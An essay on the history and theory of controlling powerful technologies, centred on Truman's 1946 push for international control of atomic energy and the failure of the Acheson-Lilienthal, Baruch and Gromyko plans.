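# Can a new general-purpose technology be controlled? Truman's 1946 call on atomic energy and other historical cases

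## What it means to control a technology

Controlling a technology means setting and enforcing rules on whether people may develop it, who may have it and what they may do with it. Governments have tried this for centuries, with technologies such as firearms, printing presses, poison gas, encryption software and refrigerants, and scientists and firms have sometimes tried it on their own. The best-known case is atomic energy. In October 1945, two months after the United States dropped the first atomic bombs, President Harry Truman called for international control of atomic energy, and in 1946 his government put a formal plan to the United Nations. No such system was created, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far more than Truman wanted, though many people had feared a much larger number. Whether this counts as control depends on the definition.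 Artificial intelligence has made the question of control newly urgent. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the option of restraint, or keep it only by making great sacrifices.

### General-purpose and dual-use technologies

Economists call a technology that comes to be used in nearly every job a general-purpose technology. The term goes back to *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg that became a journal article in 1995. By their definition, as the economists Jovanovic and Rousseau restate it, such a technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps lowering its users' costs as it improves, and makes further inventions easier. Steam power, electricity and the digital computer are the usual examples.

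The third mark is probably the biggest obstacle to control. Electricity led to the electric motor, the refrigerator and the telephone exchange, and each of these added people who would lose something if the current stopped. A nerve agent is stored in a depot for one purpose, and no similar group depends on it. A refrigerant has a few purposes, and another chemical can often replace it. A government that bans a single weapon or substance can name it, count it, and tell its owners what to use instead.

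"Dual use" is a different idea from "general purpose", though the two often go together. European Union law defines dual-use items as those that can serve both civil and military purposes, according to EUR-Lex's summary *Dual-use export controls*. More loosely, the term covers anything with both peaceful and harmful uses. The label alone does little to show whether a technology can be controlled. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, and that every modern arms control deal limits something with some civilian value.

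They look instead at two properties. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo vessel, while many military drones look just like civilian ones. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Both matter because they affect how parties to an agreement can verify that the others comply. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is everywhere, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. When both are true, states cannot accept the inspections they need.

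Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies into 29 episodes, because some technologies changed character over time, and recorded whether states agreed on limits.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use, easy to tell apart | 2 | Limits in both |
| Narrow use, hard to tell apart | 6 | Limits in 3, including nuclear and chemical weapons |
| Wide use, easy to tell apart | 16 | Limits in all, 3 of them imposed on defeated powers |
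| Wide use, hard to tell apart | 5 | Limits in 1 (biological weapons), with no verification |

The pattern is suggestive, but the sorting involves judgement. Chemical weapons and biological weapons after 1953 have the same scores on both properties but are in different rows. The row of 16 is also easy to misread, because states limited warships and military aircraft but not shipping or flight. The data do not include enabling technologies such as electricity. Vaynman and Volpe note that no international agreement has limited these technologies, but that states had little to gain from limiting them, so the absence of agreements is weak evidence that control would have failed.

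Nuclear technology counts as narrow in this scheme because it is expensive and states tend to keep it separate from their other activities. Truman's case is therefore better evidence about controlling a powerful technology than about controlling a pervasive one.

### Four kinds of control

A ban forbids making, owning or using a technology, or forbids a particular use of it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for instance, bars states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Denial means keeping a technology from others, by secrecy or export controls, while still using it oneself. European exporters, for example, need a licence to sell listed lasers, sensors or computers abroad. International control is the 1940s term for placing atomic energy under binding international rules or an international owner. The standard example is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946. *The Nuclear Analogy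 in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the plan's failure. Regulated adoption lets a technology spread while setting rules on its safety, users or uses, as governments did with the car.

Forms of control differ in who has to give something up. A government that signs a ban gives up the technology too. A government that denies the technology to others gives up only some sales, but it needs a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input or a small group of suppliers, and it loses that advantage as the technology spreads to new countries and makers. Under international control, whoever is ahead gives up the most. Regulated adoption requires the least sacrifice from everyone because it starts from the assumption that people will have the technology.

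Policies often combine different kinds of control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, leaves five with theirs, and allows all members to run reactors.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Timing is a separate problem from the choice of method. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the standard account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, society can still control it but does not know enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

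His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Seventy years later everyone could see the damage, but cities had grown up around the car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy 1996) traces this rigidity to interdependence, since changing one mature technology means changing many others. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* stresses a second, political cause, which is that people and firms that profit from a technology organise to defend it. Both causes should strongly affect a general-purpose technology, which by definition has many uses and spin-off inventions.

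Collingridge saw some hope of control in favouring decisions that societies can cheaply reverse, and thought better forecasting was a dead end. He advised keeping several options open and preferring many small units to a few huge ones, so that mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. He admitted that this flexibility is expensive. Croy objects that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate what it was worth paying to stay flexible about it, and a developer cannot spend everything on detecting errors. The advice is therefore not much use without some idea of the price of flexibility and of the danger.

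Croy seems right about this, and his solution is more convincing than Collingridge's. People rarely know nothing about a new technology's effects. The electric car of 1990 was new, but people could predict its effects far better than anyone could predict the car's in 1908.

The record since 1980 supports him. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews how industrial democracies have handled environmental and safety risks and finds that the dilemma is real but can be managed. A new product often does harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, and regulators can act on the mechanism without fully understanding the product. They usually act late. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before cleanup began, for example, but the rules did catch up. Acting late works only if the damage is slow and reversible. The article also lists the kinds of risk that these countries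 have handled less well: those with newly discovered causes, those that depend on how people and politics respond, and those from diffuse, weakly defined capabilities. The last description seems to fit general-purpose technologies.

Collingridge mostly treated knowledge as something that arrives as a technology matures. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish between learning by doing, when societies scale a technology up and see what happens, and learning by waiting, when side effects emerge at a fixed scale. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the outset. A firm chooses a scale $\ell_t$ in each period $t$. Scaling up is irreversible, so $\ell_1 \le \ell_2 \le \dots$, and the firm bears less of the harm than society does or captures more of the gains. A regulator sets a cap $\bar{\ell}_t$ and revises it as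 evidence comes in, and the firm can choose any $\ell_t \le \bar{\ell}_t$.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this moving cap, an "adaptive speed limit", gives society the best guaranteed result whatever the firm is privately learning. Roughly, if even a firm with too little to lose prefers to stay below the cap, society benefits from its caution. They also prove, for a finite set of technology levels, that no other policy with this guarantee remains worth carrying out at every later stage. But the proofs assume a single developer, a scale the regulator can observe, and a cap nobody can break, and there are historical reasons to doubt all three.

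### What counts as success

People who say that a technology was or was not controlled may have quite different results in mind.

- Never built. The physicist Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, stayed on the drawing board.
- Delayed. Investors in England left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they believed, wrongly, that Parliament had outlawed them.
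- Built but not used. Several states have made hydrogen bombs and none has used one in war.
- Confined to a few holders, as nuclear weapons have been.
- Made safer. Fatal accidents in civil aviation have fallen for decades while air travel has grown.
- Rolled back, meaning that people reduce or end the use of something already widespread. The incandescent light bulb went this way in the European Union, through what Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology* describes as a rare agreement between industry, governments and consumers.

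The Teller and sawmill examples come from legal scholar Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The sawmill example is odd but useful because the delay was real even though the supposed law behind it never existed.

The same case can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Only North Korea has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The treaty has a strong record of confining nuclear weapons, but it has failed to eliminate them, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it.

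Whether civilian nuclear power was controlled also depends on the standard used. Collingridge saw it as the clearest example of his dilemma. Opponents in many countries wanted it gone, and by that standard control failed, because reactors are still running. Judged by safety, control mostly succeeded. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the toll of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster at about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected cancer deaths, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power in 2010 alone.

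Judging a control only as a success or failure can also hide harm that the control itself causes. Petrovics (2021) argues in *The Right Tool* that research on policies meant to stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons overlooks perverse results because it uses a yes-or-no measure. The judgment can also depend on when it is made, since some abandoned technologies come back. The dissertation *Unravelling the dynamics of technological decline* examines why some return and others do not, comparing the European light bulb, cloud seeding in the United States, and the Soviet Ural computer.

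### Two difficulties in learning from history

The famous cases are not a fair sample. Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties better than technologies that were never built, which makes restraint look rarer than it was and encourages the belief that technology cannot be stopped. By his count, governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and dropped most of them. He has also listed about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many still need much more analysis.

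A dropped project is evidence of control only if somebody wanted the technology and could have made it work. People's motives for dropping a project are hard to recover. Maas attributes the early decline of the electric car in America to its unmanly image compared with the petrol car, but the poor batteries of the time seem at least as good an explanation. Searching for forgotten cases corrects one bias but risks adding another, because researchers may count every dead end as an act of restraint.

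States keep most of the agreements they sign, but this may be weak evidence that the agreements change what states do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that compliance is often high because states choose to write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. *Information and International Agreements* (2010) calls such treaties "shallow" and explains that cautious governments like them because, when it is unclear how burdensome a promise will be, the safest promise is to carry on as before.

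The other difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the control. This is a problem even for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite decades of data on nearly every country. States that never wanted the bomb had the least reason to stay out of the treaty, so a low rate of proliferation among members could reflect the treaty's effect or just who joined. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites a summary of 13 quantitative studies with varying results and asks whether the data could ever settle the question. Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened by combining data from similar countries that had no agreement, but for firearms in Tokugawa Japan they have hardly anything to combine.

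Historical cases are better evidence of how a control worked, or why it broke down, than of how much difference it made. Five questions help to explain what happened in each case.

Who held the technology? One government, three companies and a million households present different problems, and the number of holders can change within a few years. Did the rules control knowledge, a material, a machine, or only a use? How did anyone check compliance, and what did the inspected party have to reveal? How much did the parties give up by obeying? Promises that require little sacrifice are easy to keep, and a good substitute can reduce the sacrifice. What were the results, on which of the six measures, and how long did they last?

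## Truman's 1946 call and the plans to put atomic energy under international control

On 23 October 1946 President Truman welcomed the United Nations General Assembly to Flushing Meadow in New York and told the delegates that two great obligations remained. They had to agree on international controls that would confine atomic energy to peaceful purposes, and remove the fear of other weapons of mass destruction. Atomic energy took up only a few sentences of a long speech that also dealt with peace settlements, refugees and trade (Truman Library, 1946). Truman offered no new scheme because the United States had already presented one in June.

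Truman said that both agreements would be hard to reach and that neither could succeed without "fundamental precedents in the law of nations". Earlier in the speech he had said that people agree on peace as an ideal more readily than they agree to let others judge their own acts. Under international control, governments would have to accept that kind of judgement. Speaking of the peace settlements, he added that no lasting agreement could come at the expense of any nation's security, a condition the atomic plans of 1946 also had to meet.

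### From Truman's message to the UN resolution

Truman had begun to set out this policy a year earlier, in a message to Congress on 3 October 1945. He wrote that atomic energy might some day change society more than the wheel, metalworking or the steam engine had done. He wanted a domestic commission with sweeping powers over materials and plants. He also proposed talks, first with Britain and Canada and then with other nations, in the hope of giving up the bomb "if possible", but he ruled out any discussion of how to manufacture one. He reasoned that scientists everywhere already knew the basic theory and foreign researchers could catch up, so the alternative to an agreement was an arms race (Truman Library, 1945).

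On 27 October he gave a second address, which *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, treats as the foundation of American policy. No nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons for long, and no defence against them was in sight. The early steps in making nuclear material were the same for power and for weapons. The one encouraging point was that only uranium and thorium would serve as raw materials and rich ores of both were scarce, so the supply of ore might be a chokepoint.

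Truman then met the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, and on 15 November he read their joint declaration to reporters. The full text is in *The President's News Conference Following the Signing of a Joint Declaration* (Truman 1945). The three leaders offered to exchange basic science with any country that did the same. They held back the details of industrial use until there were enforceable safeguards, since the same methods would serve for weapons. They also proposed a United Nations commission with four tasks:

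- to extend the exchange of basic scientific information
- to ensure that nations used atomic energy only for peaceful purposes
- to eliminate atomic weapons from national armaments
- to protect states that complied, through inspection and other safeguards.

The commission was to work in stages, each building confidence for the next. The leaders conceded that no safeguards could by themselves stop a nation bent on aggression.

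The Soviet Union accepted the idea at a conference in Moscow in December, and the General Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. Its four tasks came almost unchanged from the November declaration. According to Wu, Soviet negotiators won one important provision. On security matters, the commission would answer to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members had a veto. By the end of January, every major power had endorsed the goal of international control, but they had not settled whether disarmament or safeguards should come first, or who would enforce the rules.

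### What people expected of atomic energy

When Truman compared atomic energy to the wheel and the steam engine, he was describing a general-purpose technology, and others had similar expectations. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of these years, reports that many people expected atomic energy to bring cheap electricity, new medicines and new farm products.

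A panel of scientists who advised the government, including the physicists Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, was more careful. They wrote that they could foresee the uses of atomic energy about as well as Michael Faraday's contemporaries could foresee the uses of electromagnetic induction. They expected atomic power to supplement coal and oil, saw no prospect of small engines for cars or aircraft, and thought that research and cancer treatment might matter more than power. Their forecast was much better than the popular one. Reactors generate electricity, drive submarines and make isotopes for hospitals, but atomic energy never spread through the economy as the electric motor did.

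The larger expectation still shaped policy. If the bomb had been the only use of atomic energy, governments might have tried to suppress the whole field, and some serious people proposed doing so anyway. Most planners wanted the benefits, so they looked for a way to control atomic energy while many countries used it. We can therefore probably learn more about general-purpose technologies from their plans than from the later history of atomic energy.

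### The precedent of aviation

Diplomats had faced a similar problem with aircraft. Between the wars many people believed an air force could quickly turn airliners into bombers, so a ban on bombers alone would favour whichever country had the most airliners. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest efforts to put aviation under international control may be the next best analogy for future technologies after the nuclear case, and Waqar Zaidi has written a history of the proposals made between 1920 and 1945. At the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932 the French war minister, André Tardieu, proposed reserving heavy bombers for the League of Nations and placing large civil aircraft under international control. The conference produced no treaty. In 1944 Australia and New Zealand wanted an international body to own and run the main air routes, but at a conference in Chicago that year governments chose national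 airlines and sovereignty over their own airspace. Atomic planners had one advantage, because in 1946 only the United States had a large atomic industry, and its government owned it, whereas many countries had aircraft makers and airlines that stood to lose from international control.

### Why the Acheson-Lilienthal board rejected inspection alone

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired them. The others were Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer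 and colleagues 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

The five men started with the same idea as most people, a treaty outlawing atomic weapons and inspectors to check compliance. They unanimously concluded that this would not work, for several reasons.

One problem with inspection was technical. A reactor that makes plutonium for a power programme can also make it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guard against misuse at every stage from the mine to the weapon. They would need to know each plant as well as its operators did. They would also have to keep up with research, because they could not search effectively for a kind of factory they had never heard of.

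Inspection also posed a human problem. The board cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates the explosive isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank, keep track of scientists and probably students, and see industrial secrets. The board thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. It also thought able scientists would not want a job that consisted of looking for evidence of bad faith, and it compared the likely recruits to the agents who had enforced Prohibition.

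The board gave most weight to rivalry between nations. As long as governments could own uranium mines and plutonium plants, they would compete for them and suspect one another, and suspicion would give each a motive to cheat first. The board still regarded inspection as vital, but wanted to reduce what the inspectors had to find.

### Dangerous and safe activities

Control was easier because uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and thorium was useful only in combination with it. The board noted that control would have been vastly harder if any country could have extracted atomic energy from clay or iron. It dismissed fusion, the process that powers the sun, as impossible on earth for the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. That mistake did only limited damage to the board's argument, because a hydrogen bomb needs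 a fission bomb to set it off and therefore still depends on uranium.

The board called an activity dangerous if it solved one of three problems in making a bomb, or could do so after subtle alterations. The problems were obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and turning these into a weapon. On this definition the dangerous activities were:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
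- enriching uranium
- running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives.

Safe activities included using radioactive tracers in medicine and operating small research reactors. Larger power reactors were a marginal case, which the board would allow under some supervision if they ran on specially treated fuel. That fuel could come only from dangerous plants, which would generate about as much power as the safe reactors. An international monopoly would therefore have produced roughly half of the world's atomic power. The board expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move and wanted it reviewed constantly.

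### An international owner

A new United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would do all the dangerous work. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate the plutonium and enrichment plants, and keep the stockpiles. It would also lease fuel to nations, license their reactors, and do its own research, even on weapons, so that no country that cheated could get ahead of it. Its engineers would learn a good deal about each country's work by advising on it.

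Under the board's plan for international ownership, any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be illegal, whatever the ore was for. Under an ordinary ban, a country could mine uranium as long as it did not intend to make bombs, so inspectors would have to work out its intentions. Barnard and colleagues argued that it is far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to prove the misuse of a lawful one. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the country to admit inspectors.

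This seems to be the best idea in the report, and it applies well beyond uranium, but it does not remove the need to find hidden sites. The board argued that nobody could hide the whole process from mine to bomb on a threatening scale. That was reasonable when enrichment required plants as enormous as the one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but the board admitted that the size of such plants was "not a law of nature".

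### Spreading the plants among nations

In 1946 all the major bomb plants were in the United States, so other countries had to rely on American goodwill or build their own. The board proposed a "strategic balance", with the Authority placing similar plants and stockpiles in several countries. United Nations guards would be little more than a token, because they could not defend a plant against the country around it. The real protection was that seizing a plant would alert other countries, which would have comparable plants on their own soil, so the seizure would in theory bring no lasting advantage.

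Other countries might have had little warning. Bernard Baruch, who soon took over the American side of the talks, told the United Nations that a country might make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, and sooner if it had prepared in secret. The scheme also meant building plants that could make bomb material in countries that had none. The board argued in its defence that every system carries risk, and that the alternative was to leave the world to national atomic arms. This argument is persuasive for the Soviet Union, which was already working on a bomb, but an international plutonium plant could have brought a weapon closer for a country with no programme of its own.

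### The mistake about denaturing

The safe power reactors depended on "denatured" fuel, which is uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with another isotope of the same element that chemical methods cannot remove. The board believed that this fuel would still run a reactor but, by any method then known, could not be used in a bomb until someone had built a complex plant to separate the isotopes. The board estimated that a government that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

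Public enthusiasm for denaturing soon went beyond these claims. General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, called together a group of its scientists, and 12 of them, including Oppenheimer, explained the limits of denaturing in a State Department press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They said that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If a plant already existed, it could take only some months. In some cases denatured material would still explode, though much less effectively. They concluded that denaturing would help within a wider system of control but could not provide safety by itself.

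Even this was too hopeful. Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is not technically possible. They are right about plutonium for practical purposes, because weapon designers can use almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes that a power reactor produces. Their statement is too strong for uranium, since most power reactors today run on uranium too dilute for a bomb, but that fuel produces plutonium as it burns. The reactors that the board wanted to leave under national control would therefore have been more dangerous than it thought, and the Authority would have had to own more of them or inspect them much more closely.

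### Giving up the American monopoly

The board wanted the Authority to begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium and then take control of them. Most of the remaining schedule was open to negotiation. The United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but Acheson's committee stressed that the plan set no date. It estimated that the information needed for the first talks might save a capable country as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme.

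The board expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years whatever happened, and the Soviet test came in less than four. In its chapter on the transition, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) assured American readers that the United States would still be well placed if the plan broke down midway, because it would have working plants on its own territory. The board thought the schedule would affect whether nations accepted the plan but not whether it could work. That distinction looks too neat, because the schedule determined which countries would be exposed, and for how long.

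### The Baruch and Gromyko plans

Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American case, largely because Congress trusted him. Wu describes Baruch's annoyance that the State Department had already published the board's report, which threatened to make him a "messenger boy". Baruch spoke to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), keeps the Authority and most of the board's reasoning. His main addition was punishment for five offences, which ranged from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the penalty.

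Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, replied on 19 June with a draft convention. Its parties would promise never to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy the ones they had. He also proposed two committees, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and one to study how to ensure compliance. The historian Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, thought these proposals "constituted no plan at all". That was true of verification, because Gromyko gave no way to check that a country had destroyed its bombs or was not making more.

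| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Authority owns or leases uranium and thorium and runs all dangerous plants | Authority owns or manages dangerous activities; its control of mines varies with the deposit | No international owner |
| Inspection | Limited, and mostly part of the Authority's other work | Free access for the Authority's staff; rigorous inspection of dangerous plants | Left to a committee on compliance |
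| Order of steps | Raw materials first; most later steps negotiable | Working controls first, then disarmament | Ban and disarmament first, then controls |
| Punishment | No fixed penalties; violations are a signal for other nations to act | Swift, certain penalties for five listed offences | Each state punishes violators under its own laws |
| Veto | No proposal to change it | No veto to protect violators | Veto stays |
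| American bombs | Production ends at an unspecified stage; no nation owns bombs in the end | Production stops and the treaty settles their disposal once controls work | Destroyed within three months |

Baruch's stand on the veto attracted a lot of attention but probably made little practical difference. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would be the threat of war, which a Security Council vote could neither create nor remove. On 31 July Gromyko denied that he wanted only national punishment and said the Council could also impose sanctions, according to a newspaper report, *Atomic Energy*, at Papers Past. He also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, because no inspection could guarantee peace. Lilienthal's board had been nearly as doubtful about inspection by itself, but it concluded that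 the world needed an international owner, while Gromyko wanted to rely on governments to keep their treaties. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered him with a list of earlier weapons bans that had failed, according to another report, *Soviet's Proposal*, also at Papers Past.

The order of steps mattered more than the veto. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a uranium survey while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped partway after giving up very little. They attribute it to Baruch's plan, but the board had also put raw materials first. The sequence in Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided, since the United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, before anyone had agreed how to check what other countries were doing. Both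 plans failed Truman's test because each required the other side to accept the greater risk first. The commission ended the year without a plan that both governments would accept.

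## Why the 1946 negotiations failed

After the opening speeches in June 1946, the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission argued for six months. In October, their Scientific and Technical Committee reported that it saw no technical reason why control would not be feasible. The serious disagreements were political, and neither Washington nor Moscow moved far on them. On 30 December the Commission approved a report built on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

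### From June to December

Baruch made the veto issue his main cause, although Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both thought it mattered little. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch could hardly give way because he had told Americans so often that the issue was vital.

The sharpest American criticism came from Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce and a former vice-president, who sent Truman a long letter on 23 July. *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (Wallace, 1946) is an abridged version. Wallace asked Truman to imagine how bomb tests, new long-range bombers and a ring of air bases looked from Moscow. He wanted an atomic energy treaty with a definite sequence of events, and he warned that the talks were heading for deadlock. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, which were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium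 (quoted in Zaidi and Dafoe). Wallace objected that Baruch was asking it to reveal information about both before the United States decided whether to continue.

Truman was unimpressed by Wallace's letter. In a note dated 17 September, he wrote that he had told his staff he had received "a great political document" (Truman Library, 1946). The Commerce Department published the letter the next day because it expected a leak, according to the newspaper report *Wallace Again* (Papers Past). Truman demanded Wallace's resignation on 20 September. According to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Baruch then accused Wallace of misinformation or "complete distortion", and Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had created the impasse.

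In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory, and American officials expected mild criticism at most. But on 29 October he told the General Assembly that Baruch's plan was a device to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that one side's atomic bombs might meet with "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else" from the other. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center) describes the cables behind this speech, which also record a Soviet concession. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, had complained that Soviet diplomats seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. But these bodies would sit within the Security Council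 system, so the Soviet Union would keep a veto over them.

Baruch wanted an immediate vote on his plan. When most of the Commission opposed him, he made his first concession in months, according to Time's *Atomic Age*. He was conceding a point of procedure to friendly governments. Under a Canadian compromise, the members accepted the plan in principle on 20 December and left a working committee to adjust the wording. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946) reports a vote of ten to none, with Poland abstaining and Gromyko withdrawing from the discussion.

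In the final vote, the Atomic Energy Commission voted to send its first report to the Security Council, as the reporter Peter Kihss (1946) wrote in a dispatch collected in *1946*. Historians sometimes mistake this vote for a decision of the Security Council, as Zaidi and Dafoe do. Australia's delegates confirmed that the Commission had voted in a cable that evening, *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), which lists Gromyko's objections. He still wanted a ban on atomic weapons first, and he complained that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council and that its treatment of the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter.

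The Commission had met 82 times in 28 weeks, by Time's count. Its members produced two more reports and admitted in the last one, in May 1948, that they had reached a stalemate. Wu records that the talks stopped in November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet test. According to OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, the plan had already failed by early 1947.

### Was Washington still trying?

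Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda. They think Truman himself lost interest once he decided that concessions would not restrain an aggressive Soviet foreign policy. On 23 October he still told the General Assembly that the United States was not discouraged and would seek agreement by every possible means.

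The conduct of the talks mostly supports Zaidi and Dafoe. Baruch made no important change to his terms between June and December. The plants at Oak Ridge kept making as much uranium-235 as they could, according to a history from one of them, the Y-12 National Security Complex. When Baruch resigned in January, Truman called the ten-to-nothing vote a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal in his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, although the vote had brought agreement with Moscow no closer. A little evidence points the other way. In November the American ambassador in Moscow told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that Truman was interested in atomic control, and asked to see Stalin.

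Even if Truman expected the talks to fail, he would probably have welcomed a treaty on the American terms. To that extent he was sincere in his assurance of "every possible means", but those means did not include changing the terms.

### Stalin's bomb

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Holloway warns against reading the careful cables of late 1946 as a sign that Stalin wanted a treaty. By attacking Baruch's plan and offering a coherent alternative, Soviet diplomats could reduce whatever political advantage the United States drew from its monopoly. Stalin also opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil and, as far as historians can tell, did not greatly fear an arms race. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up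 his.

This is the best evidence that no agreement was possible, but it is not proof. Gromyko was recalling a decision that his government regarded as a triumph. A crash programme would also have been a sensible precaution for a leader willing to bargain, and the United States kept making bombs while it negotiated. But historians have found almost no evidence that Stalin was willing to bargain.

### The American monopoly

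Many American officials saw no urgent need for a deal. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and the bomb seemed the only counterweight to the Red Army in Europe. Officials also expected the American monopoly to last a long time. From November 1945 General Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, because he thought it lacked precision industry and, more importantly, good uranium ore. In December 1945 he claimed that an Allied buying organisation controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output.

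The Soviet test came in August 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run much of America's wartime science, had been far more accurate in 1944, when they estimated that other countries could catch up within four years. Zaidi and Dafoe credit the researcher Carl Shulman with a simple reason to have doubted Groves: Soviet national output in 1946 was roughly 14 times the total cost of the American bomb project.

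The monopoly was also much weaker than most officials believed. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were.

Better information might have changed American policy, but it is hard to say in which direction. Truman would have had good reason to trade away the atomic monopoly while it still had value if he had expected it to last only three more years, but he might just as easily have decided to build more bombs before negotiating if he had known he had seven.

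### Secrecy, spies and the Atomic Energy Act

Groves's estimate went largely unchallenged because of secrecy. He treated the effort to buy up uranium as a state secret, so other officials could not examine the assumption behind his estimate. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard disagreed with him, but wartime security rules kept them from making their case widely.

In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had operated in Canada and the United States, and support for international control fell. Many Americans believed that the bomb depended on a single "atomic secret" that a spy could steal. In surveys in September 1945, about 70 per cent opposed sharing it, although 90 per cent expected other countries to build a bomb soon anyway. Physicists replied that no such secret existed and that the hard part was industrial. The American government had published a semi-technical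 history of the bomb project, the Smyth Report, a few days after Hiroshima. Groves supported publication, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. Historians disagree about how much the spying itself changed American policy towards Moscow.

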